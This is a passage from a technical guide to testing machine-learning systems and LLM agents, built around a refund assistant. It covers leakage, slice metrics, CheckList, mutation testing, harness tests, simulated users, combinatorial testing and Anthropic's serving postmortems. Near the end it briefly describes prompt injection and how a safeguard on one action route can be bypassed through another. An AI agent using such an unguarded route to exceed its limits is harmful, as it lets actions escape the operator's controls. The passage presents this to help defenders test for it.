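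Leakage can also come from a column. Suppose the table records whether the shop blocked the customer's account, which clerks do only after confirming fraud. A classifier that uses this column will look almost perfect on past requests and fail on live ones, where the column is still empty. To prevent this, the team can note when each value becomes known and exclude any that becomes known after the decision. The team can also train a small model on each column alone. Breck and colleagues suggest this to find out which features are useful, but it also exposes a column that predicts fraud suspiciously well.

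The language model is harder to check if the shop rents it from another company, because the shop cannot search the training data for its own test messages. Messages the shop has never published are less likely to be in that data than examples from a public benchmark, and newly written messages are even less likely to be there.

### Accuracy on each slice

Once the data and code are sound, the team can measure the trained models on each slice of the held-out set. Breck and colleagues give the example of a model whose global accuracy rises by 1% while its accuracy for one country falls by half. They say such problems often occur because part of the training data was lost or arrived late. For each slice, they suggest an absolute limit, such as an error rate below 5%, and a limit on the change from the previous version, such as less than 1%. The limit on change catches a sudden drop in performance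 on a slice that still meets the absolute limit.

The useful slices are groups for which the model might behave differently. For the fraud classifier, these include new accounts, guest customers, expensive orders and each country the shop delivers to. Some slices will contain few frauds. If only 12 of the 100 held-out frauds come from new accounts, catching one more or one fewer changes the share caught in that slice by about 8 percentage points. The team can add older frauds to the slice to measure this share more precisely, but must leave them out when estimating how common fraud is.

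Breck and colleagues also recommend regularly comparing the model with a very simple one. For example, the shop could send every claim from an account less than 30 days old to a clerk. If this rule stops as much fraud as the classifier, with no more needless checks, the shop may not need the classifier.

### Behavioural tests

A low score on a slice shows where a model fails but often not why. A behavioural test uses inputs made to check one specific thing the model should do. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known method of behavioural testing, for models that process language. The tester lists capabilities the task requires, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and writes up to three types of test for each.

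A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes an irrelevant part of the input and checks that the output stays the same. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction and checks that it does. Invariance and directional tests check metamorphic relations, which are expected relations between the outputs for related inputs, so they work on past requests that nobody has labelled.

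| Type | What the tester does | The test fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Gives the language model 200 messages such as "The kettle isn't damaged, but it's the wrong size" | The recorded reason is anything but "wrong size" |
| Invariance | Switches the gift-wrapping mark on or off in 1,000 past requests | The fraud score moves by more than 0.05, or the request changes between payment and clerk |
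| Directional expectation | Adds three refunds in the past month to each customer's history | The fraud score falls by more than 0.05 |

The 200 messages come from a template with gaps for the negation, the item and the complaint. Four ways of writing "isn't", ten items and five ways of describing a wrong size give 4 × 10 × 5 = 200 combinations. The variety matters because a model may handle "isn't damaged" correctly and still get "arrived without any damage" wrong.

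Ribeiro and colleagues showed that a model can score well on held-out data and still fail on simple sentences. They tested commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judge whether a text is positive or negative. All three misjudged at least 90% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". BERT, a research model, was right on 91.5% of held-out sentences containing a negation but misjudged 85% of these simple ones.

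In another test, a reading-comprehension model that scored 93 out of 100 on its benchmark read short texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to name the doctor. It wrongly chose the man 89% of the time when the woman was the doctor, but wrongly chose the woman only 3% of the time when the man was. These models date from 2019 and 2020, and current ones handle such sentences far better.

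The method also helped people who already tested their models carefully. The Microsoft team behind one of the commercial services spent about five hours with CheckList, implemented about 20 tests and found many faults it had not known about. In a separate experiment, 18 people with experience of language models each spent two hours testing a model that recognises duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 faults that they considered worth fixing. Those with the list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, which takes almost no effort to adopt, although each group had only six people.

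A model's failure rate on a template can differ greatly from its error rate in use. If a model fails half of the "wrong size" messages but only 1 customer in 500 writes that way, it will misread about 2 of the shop's 2,000 daily requests. A test's expectations can also be wrong. The invariance test assumes that gift wrapping has nothing to do with fraud, but if thieves prefer gift-wrapped orders, a classifier that fails the test may be the better one. The team should settle such questions before making the test a condition of release.

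Passing a test is also limited evidence that a model behaves well. The commercial services correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the services are fair, only that they aren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test. They add that CheckList cannot be used directly to find labelling errors or worst-case security problems.

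### The ML Test Score

In 2017, Breck and colleagues proposed an early way to judge whether a team has enough tests. They listed 28 recommended tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for carrying out a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. Its final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

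If the refund team scores 4.5 for data, 3 for model development, 2.5 for infrastructure and 0.5 for monitoring, its ML Test Score is 0.5, the lowest of the four. A score above 0 but no higher than 1 means the system may have serious holes in its reliability. A score above 3 and up to 5 indicates testing strong enough for critical systems. Using the lowest score stops a team from making up for missing monitoring tests with more data tests, but it also means that months of work on the other sections leave the score unchanged.

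Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google and found that no test on the list was used by more than 80% of them. The interviews also led one team to realise that it had no way to notice if its worldwide service made poor predictions in a single country.

The score is a limited measure of quality because every test counts equally and developers get the point for a test whether or not it can find a fault. Breck and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical system would count as "reasonably tested" if its developers used Google's TFX framework and followed the standard recommendations. They wrote the list mainly for models that learn continuously from labelled data. The list still suits the fraud classifier well, but a shop that rents its language model cannot check whether the training is reproducible.

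### Code coverage and mutation score

Ordinary code has more direct measures of test coverage. Line coverage is the share of lines that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they exercise, such as the "yes" and "no" of each condition. Both show what the tests have missed, but a line can run without any test checking its result.

The code for the refund rule has a single condition, which requires the amount to be at most 100 and the fraud score to be below 0.7. Suppose the team has two tests, both with a fraud score of 0.2. One checks that a claim for €40 goes through, and the other checks that a claim for €400 reaches a clerk. Together the tests run every line and both branches, so coverage is 100%.

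Mutation testing measures whether tests notice faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. A changed copy is called a mutant, and a test that passes on the original but fails on the mutant "kills" it. The mutation score is the number of mutants killed divided by the total. The refund rule might have these four mutants:

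| Change to the rule | Do the €40 and €400 tests notice? | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| "At most 100" becomes "below 100" | No | A claim for exactly €100 must go through |
| 100 becomes 101 | No | A claim for €100.01 must reach a clerk |
| "And" becomes "or" | Yes, because the €400 claim goes through | The €400 claim |
| "Below 0.7" becomes "at most 0.7" | No | A €40 claim with a score of exactly 0.7 must reach a clerk |

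The two tests kill one of the four mutants, so their mutation score is 25% despite full coverage. The three additional tests raise it to 100%. In larger programs a perfect score is often impossible, because some changes have no effect on what the program does.

### Tests of the code around language models

A harness is the code around a language model that builds its input, reads its output and carries out its actions. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined the harnesses of ten popular open-source agents, including OpenClaw and OpenHands. It traced which lines of code processed the model's output or ran only for certain outputs. In the refund assistant, such code would include the function that reads the amount from the language model's record.

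On average, the agents' own tests ran 44% of these lines and killed 34% of the mutants in them. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% ran without making any test fail. More coverage alone would therefore leave many faults undetected. Results varied widely between agents. The tests of Kimi Code, a programming assistant, covered 93% of the lines and killed 71% of the mutants, while those of RD-Agent, which automates research and development, covered 5% and killed 4%.

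Line coverage was somewhat higher across the projects as a whole, at 49%, than in the code that depends on model output, but branch coverage was lower, at 37% compared with 41%. These figures therefore don't show that developers neglect this code in particular. In a sample of 700 decision points, tests covered every outcome for half of those that enforce a policy, but for only 18% of those that handle recovery from errors and 14% of those that coordinate the agent's work.

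Xiong and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to setting up realistic conditions. A made-up model response must have the right fields, and the surrounding program must be in a state where that response could occur. They built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests and gives the model guidance on these requirements and a way to look up the relevant code. HarnessTester detected 43 of 250 past faults that the projects' existing tests had missed, while the best existing generators detected 2. A version without this support detected 15.

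HarnessTester compared well with the other generators, but it still missed 207 of the 250 faults, even though Xiong and colleagues told every generator which function or class contained the fault. Another 7 of its tests appeared to detect a fault but checked something else, in some cases because they supplied inputs that the real program would never produce.

HarnessTester also found 122 faults in recent versions of the agents. The developers already knew of 34, and had confirmed 69 of the other 88 by the time of publication. Another 11 were in a project that was no longer accepting reports. One confirmed fault was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Its code replaced passwords and other secrets with a placeholder before saving the agent's history, but did not replace secrets in a list inside another list. Ordinary tests with a secret in a plain sentence would have passed,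 but this test put a fake credential in a nested list, saved the history and found the credential in the file.

### Neuron coverage

Code coverage is almost useless for judging how thoroughly a trained network has been tested, because a single input usually runs every line of the code that calculates the output. In 2017 Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead in *DeepXplore*. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons (its small computing units) that at least one test input activates. A neuron is active if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. If the fraud classifier has 1,000 neurons and the test requests activate 620 of them, neuron coverage is 62%.

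Neuron coverage is the share of a model's neurons that a set of tests activates. It was proposed on the grounds that inactive neurons, like lines of code that never run, might hide untested behaviour. The comparison is weak because a programmer can usually say what a line of code is for, whereas one neuron may contribute to thousands of unrelated predictions. Coverage also depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as active, and if that is low, a few ordinary inputs can activate nearly every neuron.

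Experiments have cast doubt on neuron coverage as a testing measure. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs and predictions biased towards particular classes.

Yuan, Pang and Wang replied in 2023, in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, that the mistake was to count neurons one at a time. Their measure describes how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. They found that it rose with the diversity of the test inputs and helped generate inputs that exposed more varied errors. These results are a good reason to use coverage to search for new test cases, but they don't justify a release gate such as "90% of neurons covered", because a network can be wrong on an input that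 activates no new neuron.

### What open-source projects test

Openja and colleagues classified 1,588 test cases from 11 open-source machine-learning projects, including a self-driving system, a speech recogniser and a drug-discovery tool. On average, 29% were unit tests of code, 27% tested a model in isolation and 18% tested data. Together these made up about three-quarters of the tests, slightly more than the 70% that the 70/20/10 rule of thumb assigns to unit tests. Only 6% were integration tests and the share of end-to-end tests rounded to zero, compared with 20% and 10% under the rule.

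The tests also concentrated on a few of the properties that Openja and colleagues identified. More than half checked the most common fifth, mainly whether results were correct and consistent. Tests of bias and fairness made up at most about 6% of any project's tests, and the true share is probably lower because the category included checks for overfitting, a model's tendency to memorise its training data. The 11 projects were popular and already had tests, so they are probably better tested than open-source projects in general.

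Ali, Riganelli and Mariani (2024) conducted a larger survey that also covered less careful projects. In *Testing in the Evolving World of DL Systems*, they examined 300 popular deep-learning projects and found tests in 232, but only 128 (43% of the 300) had tests of the model itself. They identified model tests partly by file and folder names, so they may have missed some, but many developers seem to test the code around a model and rely on a benchmark score to evaluate the model.

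### Faults between parts

A project can pass thorough unit tests and still fail when its parts are connected. Suppose the shop adds "arrived late" to the list of reasons the language model can record. The model's tests pass because it picks the new reason correctly. The function that prepares the classifier's input converts any unfamiliar reason to "other", as specified, so its tests pass too. The classifier still performs well on past requests, none of which contain the new reason. But in those requests "other" mostly indicated fraud, so honest customers with late parcels now get high fraud scores and have to wait for a clerk.

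A similar fault can occur when two pieces of code calculate the same feature, one for training and one for live requests. Each may pass its own tests even if, say, only one counts a cancelled refund as a refund. Breck and colleagues found that such mismatches had caused problems for many teams at Google, yet the test for them was among the least used of the 28. It requires the values from both pieces of code for the same request, so testing each piece separately is not enough.

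## Integration and end-to-end tests

Integration tests check for faults that appear only when connected parts run together, such as the late-parcel fault. End-to-end tests run a whole refund, from the customer's first message to the payment.

### Faults that arise between parts

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that machine-learning systems are often quick to build but very expensive to maintain. They traced part of the expense to a principle they call "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model combines its inputs, so changing one can alter the influence of all the others. The principle also covers settings, thresholds and the choice of training data.

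Even correcting a faulty input can do damage. Suppose the shop buys an address check from another company, and for years the check has wrongly flagged newly built homes as risky. The classifier has learned to ignore the flag for those addresses. If the company fixes the error without telling anyone, the classifier will keep ignoring the flag even though it is now correct. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of such an input until the team has tested the new version, although the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain it.

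Training-serving mismatch, in which training code and live code give a model different values for the same case, can arise even if both count in the same way. Suppose the shop's training code counts a customer's recent refund claims from the full order database. The live code has to answer quickly, so it reads a summary table that a script refreshes every night. A fraudster who claims at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00 has counts of 0, 1 and 2 in the training data, but a count of 0 all three times in live use. The classifier has learned that several claims in one morning suggest fraud, and its held-out score includes the cases it caught that way, but the live counts never show that pattern.

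To find such a mismatch, the team sends 2,000 requests from one past day through the live code in a test environment and saves the values it calculates. The training code then calculates the same values as they stood at the moment of each request, and a program compares the two sets column by column. Whole numbers should match exactly. Even if 97% of requests match, someone should look at which ones differ, because the other 60 could include most of the day's 40 frauds. Using one shared function for training and live requests removes many of these faults, but not this one, because the function would still read two different tables.

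Mismatched formats are simpler but just as easy to miss. If the language model writes 3 April as "03/04" and the next function reads it as 4 March, a late return can look like an early one. A test that uses 3 March passes, because "03/03" means the same day in both formats.

A prompt can also contain adjustments for one particular model. Suppose the shop's old language model guessed missing details, so the team added a line telling it to leave a field blank if in any doubt. A newer model follows the line more literally and leaves the amount blank whenever a customer writes "about €40". Those requests go to a clerk, even though the new model is better at reading messages.

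Changes that are harmless separately can cause problems when combined. To reduce needless checks, one developer retrains the classifier to give generally lower scores, and another raises the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8. The retrained classifier catches 83% of fraud with the old threshold, and the old classifier catches 82% with the new one. Both results meet the 80% criterion, but with both changes the assistant catches only 71%. Sculley and colleagues warn that a manually set threshold may no longer be valid after the model learns from new data. The team therefore has to test the merged version, even if each change has passed on its own.

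### Adding the real parts step by step

It is easiest to start with stand-ins and replace them with real parts one at a time. A new failure then probably comes from the part just added.

| Step | What is real | What the step buys | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract tests | One part at a time | Shows within seconds which part broke an agreed format | Values in the right format that are wrong |
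| Mocks or recorded responses | The shop's own code | Repeatable tests of rare events, such as a refused payment | Anything the real model or service does differently |
| Live model | The code and the language model | Shows how the current model responds to the current prompt | Mistakes that build up over a conversation |
| Whole tasks in a sandbox | Everything except the customers and the money | Shows whether a request ends with the right payment | How real customers behave |

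### Contract tests

A contract is a written agreement about what one part supplies and the next part accepts. The contract for the language model's record might state that the amount is a whole number of cents, that the order number is text with its leading zeros, and that the reason comes from version 4 of the list. A contract test checks one part against the contract without running the other.

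On the supplying side, the tester runs a few hundred messages through the language model and has a program check every record. On the receiving side, the tester passes in every allowed reason and checks that the code handles each as intended. Records that break the contract should go to a clerk, because code that tries to repair a strange record may turn it into one that looks plausible but is wrong. In the late-parcel case, the new reason would have needed version 5 of the list, and the function that accepted only version 4 would have failed its contract test before release.

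Contracts between learned components should also specify what a number means. Sculley and colleagues criticise passing plain numbers without information about the model that produced them and how other code should use them. A fraud score of 0.3 satisfies any contract that requires only a number between 0 and 1. If the classifier's version is sent with the score, the receiving code can reject a threshold that the team chose for a different version.

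### Mocks and recorded responses

A tester can replace the language model with a mock, choose what the mock returns, and check what the rest of the assistant does with it. One test can supply a record for €100.01 and check that no call reaches the payment service. Another can mock the payment service, have it refuse the payment, and check that the customer doesn't receive a message promising the money. A real model or service could take days to produce these situations.

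*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services test agents this way. Their software keeps a trace, a record of every model call and tool call the agent makes while answering a message. The tests check the trace instead of the wording of the reply. To test another language, the tester only has to translate the customer's message, because the same check still applies.

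The engineers can switch from a mock to the live model mid-conversation. In one test of an assistant for drivers, prepared responses cover the greeting and a check of the vehicle. The live model must then handle a request for winter tyres next Monday. The test passes if the trace shows that the agent looked up the available appointments and booked one for the right reason. Without the prepared opening, the conversation might go differently on each run and never reach the booking.

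Kohl and colleagues warn that a test that mocks every interacting part gives no real insight into how the parts work together. They report faster diagnosis and easier testing in their own projects, but did not measure these gains or compare teams with and without the method.

Recorded responses are real replies that the team saves and plays back later. They include oddities that a programmer writing a mock would not think of, such as a payment service that returns an empty field for customers without a middle name. However, recordings go out of date. If the payment service changes its format in June, a test that uses replies from March still passes.

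A recorded reply from a language model is valid only for the exact prompt that produced it. If a developer rewrites the prompt and the test plays back the old reply, the test passes no matter what the new prompt contains. The playback code should therefore fail when the new input differs from the recorded one, so that someone has to make a new recording.

### The live model and the live server

Next, the team connects the real language model and keeps the payment service as a mock. The team now needs to run each test as many times as the test plan specifies and check the results against the plan's pass rate. The tests should use the exact prompt, settings and model version intended for release. Results from the same model with another prompt or on another company's servers may not apply to the released system.

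Integration and end-to-end tests also cover the server software. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) examined bugs in five programs that run language models on servers. More than 35% of the bugs had symptoms other than a crash, such as unexpected output, so checking that the server returns an answer is not enough. The study recommends concentrating tests on combinations of settings, compatibility with different models, numerical precision and simultaneous requests.

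The fraud classifier needs an integration test that covers every step from raw data to a live score. Google's *Production ML systems*, a guide for developers, recommends a fast version and a slow version. For the shop, the fast version might use 1,000 past refunds to calculate the features, train a small classifier, load it into a copy of the live server and score ten requests. It takes a few minutes and can run after every change. The slow version uses all the data and runs continuously in the background, so it can find values too rare to appear among 1,000 refunds. Google also advises loading every new model into an isolated copy of the server before release, because a recently trained model may use operations that older server software lacks.

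### Whole tasks with simulated users

Many refunds take several messages. For example, the customer forgets the order number, the assistant asks for it, and the customer then mentions a second item. To test many such conversations, teams use a simulated user, a language model instructed to play a customer. The team writes a private brief for each task, which might describe a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, who wants €40 back and who will look up the order number only if asked.

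The conversation takes place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system with invented customers, its own database and a payment service that moves no money. When the conversation ends, a program compares the order and payment records with the expected result. It then resets the database so that one test cannot affect the next.

Simulated customers are easier to serve than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, a public benchmark. The same AI agent also did the tasks with 31 simulators playing the customer. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start and complained less. Of the messages from one simulator, GPT-4o, 49% were polite, compared with 15% for people,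 and 1% were short, compared with 29% for people.

More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically, and better instructions did not easily fix the problem. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed. Some features of its messages improved, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

The agent succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, so a low success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

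The choice of user simulator can affect a score as much as a new version of the agent does. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested one agent on 375 tasks with seven simulators, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. Each task was run only once per simulator, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. In 24.4% of the conversations that counted as successes, the simulated user had broken its instructions. One opened by giving a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. Another said it was switching off a phone's airplane mode but never did.

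The simulator's most common violation was giving information too early. This barely changed the agent's pass rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. A task still counted as a success when the agent skipped some of the work under test, so the pass rate doesn't help detect this violation. For the refund assistant, a program can search each conversation for an order number that appears before the assistant has asked for one, and discard the conversation if the simulator was instructed to wait.

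Simulators also represent some customers less well than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. With simulated users, the agent scored too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct the score.

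The automatic check of the records is sometimes wrong. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failed. They also judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that had passed. A strict comparison can reject an acceptable alternative, such as a refund to store credit that the customer agreed to, so the team should list every acceptable final state.

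Simulated users are still useful for comparing two versions of an assistant, as long as both face the same simulator, but the resulting success rate doesn't predict how often the assistant will succeed with customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full set of tasks with simulators and then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each area. If the versions rank differently in the two sets of results, the team shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking.

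### Combinations of settings

A complete system also has settings that can interfere with one another. If the refund assistant has 12 on/off settings, it has 2¹², or 4,096, possible configurations. At ten minutes per configuration, testing them all would take about 28 days.

Pairwise testing is a common compromise. It covers every combination of values for every pair of settings. Twelve settings form 66 pairs, each with four combinations (both on, both off, or either one on alone), which makes 264 combinations. Each configuration covers 66 of them at once, so a few well-chosen configurations are enough. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the minimum for 12 settings as seven. With the settings labelled A to L, these seven configurations work:

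| Configuration | Settings that are off |
|---|---|
| 1 | All twelve |
| 2 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A, E, F, G |
| 4 | B, E, H, I |
| 5 | C, F, J, K |
| 6 | D, H, J, L |
| 7 | G, I, K, L |

The method is to turn every setting off in configuration 1 and then turn each one on in exactly four of the other six, using a different four for each setting. Any two settings are then both off in configuration 1 and both on in at least one other, because two groups of four chosen from six must overlap. Each setting is also on at least once while the other is off, because the two groups are different but the same size. There are 15 ways to choose four configurations out of six, so seven configurations are enough for up to 15 settings, while six are enough for only ten.

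This plan can miss a fault that needs three settings at once. Suppose setting A makes the assistant retry a payment if no confirmation arrives within ten seconds. Setting H sends second attempts through a backup payment service, and setting K saves payment records once a minute instead of immediately. If the first payment goes through but its confirmation is late, the customer gets the money twice. With A off, the assistant makes no second attempt. With H off, the original service recognises the duplicate and refuses it. With K off, the assistant finds the first payment in its records and stops. All seven configurations in the table have at least one of A, H and K off, so a test with a late confirmation passes in every one.

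Any seven configurations must miss at least one combination of values for every group of three settings, because three two-valued settings have eight combinations. According to Lawrence and colleagues, it takes 15 configurations to cover every group of three among 12 settings, and 24 to cover every group of four. Both numbers are far smaller than the 4,096 possible configurations, so a team that can automate its tests has little reason to stop at pairs.

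How many settings to test together depends on how many a typical fault involves. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that in the US standards agency's studies between 1999 and 2004, one or two factors triggered most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, add that nobody has reported a failure involving more than six. NIST therefore regards tests of all four-way to six-way combinations as very strong assurance, though not a guarantee.

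The NIST studies are older than language models, so applying them to systems that contain one requires some caution. Some relevant conditions, such as how many requests a server handles at once, are not in any settings file. One run per configuration also may not be enough. If a fault affects 1% of requests in a bad configuration, a test of 100 requests will miss it 37% of the time.

### Three serving bugs at Anthropic

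In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the reports to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the models.

One bug, starting on August 5, sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers intended for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. At first, this affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one bad answer after another. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

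Another bug came from a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25 to servers with Google's TPU chips. The bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some computer code contained obvious errors.

The bug in token selection had a history going back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable next token sometimes vanished from the list the model picks from, and added a workaround. They later found that this happened because parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could rank different tokens as most probable. In late August 2025, they corrected this and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

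But the workaround had also been hiding another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The results could also change depending on which operations had run just before, or whether debugging tools were switched on. The repair was correct, but it made the system worse by exposing this bug, and testing the repair in a single configuration could easily have missed the problem.

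Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks before a release, had engineers try out changes by hand, and gave new versions to small "canary" groups of users first. The evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, and also because they were too noisy. Suppose the wrong kind of server cut the success rate on a request from 84% to 64%. If this affected 0.8% of requests, the overall rate would fall by only 0.16 percentage points, when even a 3-point fall takes thousands of cases to detect. If it affected 16% of requests, the overall rate would fall by 3.2 points.

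The same arithmetic is probably one reason the canary groups did not reveal the routing bug. An adjustment to server load made the bug serious, but engineers did not at first connect that change with the quality of answers. User reports were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different hardware. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

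Anthropic fixed the routing, replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, because an evaluation can't find a routing bug if all its requests are routed correctly. Searching the routing log for short requests that reached a long-context server takes less work, since a program can do it without judging any answers. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, 1,000 log entries would contain about eight such requests.

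### Three product changes in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained again. This time the servers were working properly, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product around the model.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, because long waits made the program look frozen. Its internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users turned out to prefer better results to shorter waits, which the tests couldn't have shown, and the company reversed the change on April 7.

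A change to Claude Code on March 26 contained a bug. The program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for its previous choices remain available to it. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the new code was supposed to clear old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it cleared the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. Users also seem to have reached their usage limits faster, because the program could no longer reuse stored parts of the conversation.

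The bug got through human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It occurred only in stale sessions and involved the interaction between the code that manages the conversation, the interface to the model and the model's reasoning feature. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displays reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

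An end-to-end test for this bug would have to move the clock forward by more than an hour and then run at least two turns. On the first turn after the break, the correct code and the faulty code both clear the old reasoning, so a test that stops there would miss the bug. The test can use a mock that records the requests instead of a live model, because exactly which pieces of reasoning each request should contain is known in advance.

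The remaining change was an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before the user's message. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the new model on April 16. During the later investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and the company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

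The drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation. An adjustment for the new model's wordiness had therefore also harmed an older model that received the same prompt. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to apply instructions written for one model to that model only.

### Which tests to rerun after a change

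A team can rerun contract tests and tests with mocks after every change, but running every live-model test that often soon becomes expensive, so the team mainly has to choose which live-model tests to run. Kohl and colleagues advise rerunning tests after any change to the prompt, the model, the tools or the documents an agent consults. If a developer changes only the function that formats payment requests, the team can select the tests whose traces include that function. A new prompt or model may change any answer, so the team needs a selection from the whole suite.

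*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 ways of choosing which tasks to run, using ten public benchmarks for agents. One method groups the tasks by visible features, such as the software project, the length of the text and whether it contains an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn. For one agent, running 100 tasks chosen this way from a set of 500 programming tasks reduced the cost from $225 to $47, and the estimated success rate was off by 0.8 percentage points.

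On the same 500 tasks, the method's median error across 13 agents was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. It was less reliable on a set of programming-contest problems, where its median error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random selection. A team that wants to use such a method should first try it on results the team already has. Random selection is a sensible default because it doesn't systematically favour easy or hard tasks.

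Developers can find more failures by testing agents on difficult tasks. When Asgari and colleagues had a language model rate the difficulty of the 500 tasks and ran the 100 hardest, the agents typically failed 53 of them, compared with about 27 in a random hundred. Results from the hardest tasks therefore greatly overstate how often an agent fails overall. The shop could keep a random sample for estimating the agent's success rate and a list of difficult requests for finding faults. It should also always rerun the tests for invariants and past failures, however easy they look.

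Even a well-chosen reduced suite is too imprecise for some decisions. Its error of 1.8 points is more than half of the 3-point drop the shop wants to detect, so the reduced suite is suitable for daily work and the full suite for a release.

### What open-source agent projects test

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, September 2026) examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. It found conventional tests in 87.3% of them and tests of security or safety in 60.5%. About half (49.7%) had evaluations, benchmarks or similar tests of what the agent does over one or more steps. Only eight projects (5.1%) had tests for prompt injection (hostile text meant to redirect the agent) or similar attacks.

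These figures show whether a type of test was present in a project's public files, not whether it worked. Companies may also keep some tests private. The sample includes only projects with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and many of them are programming assistants, so it doesn't represent all agents.

Dai and colleagues found that in 152 of the projects, an agent could take the same kind of action by more than one route, for example by changing a file with a file tool or with a typed command. A safeguard on one route may not cover the others, and tests of single parts are likely to miss this weakness. Of the projects whose agents could run commands on the host computer, 30.4% had no visible sandbox or other isolation for those commands.

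They recommend attaching each safeguard to what it protects instead of to one interface, and giving each route a test that fails if someone removes the safeguard. Suppose the refund assistant checks the €100 limit in its web chat code, and the shop later lets customers write by email. If the email code calls the payment service directly, the €100.01 test still passes in the chat, but an email can trigger a €400 refund. The shop should move the check into the code that makes the payment and run the €100.01 test through both channels. It can then delete the check in a test copy of the code and confirm that both tests fail.

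## Stress tests under heavy load and degraded inputs

An ordinary end-to-end test gives the refund assistant one conversation at a time, with a readable message and working tools. On the Monday after a big sale, the shop might receive ten days' requests in one day, some of them garbled, while the payment service responds slowly. Such conditions arise without an attacker, and a team recreates them to find out how much the system can handle and what it does beyond that point.

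### Load and queues

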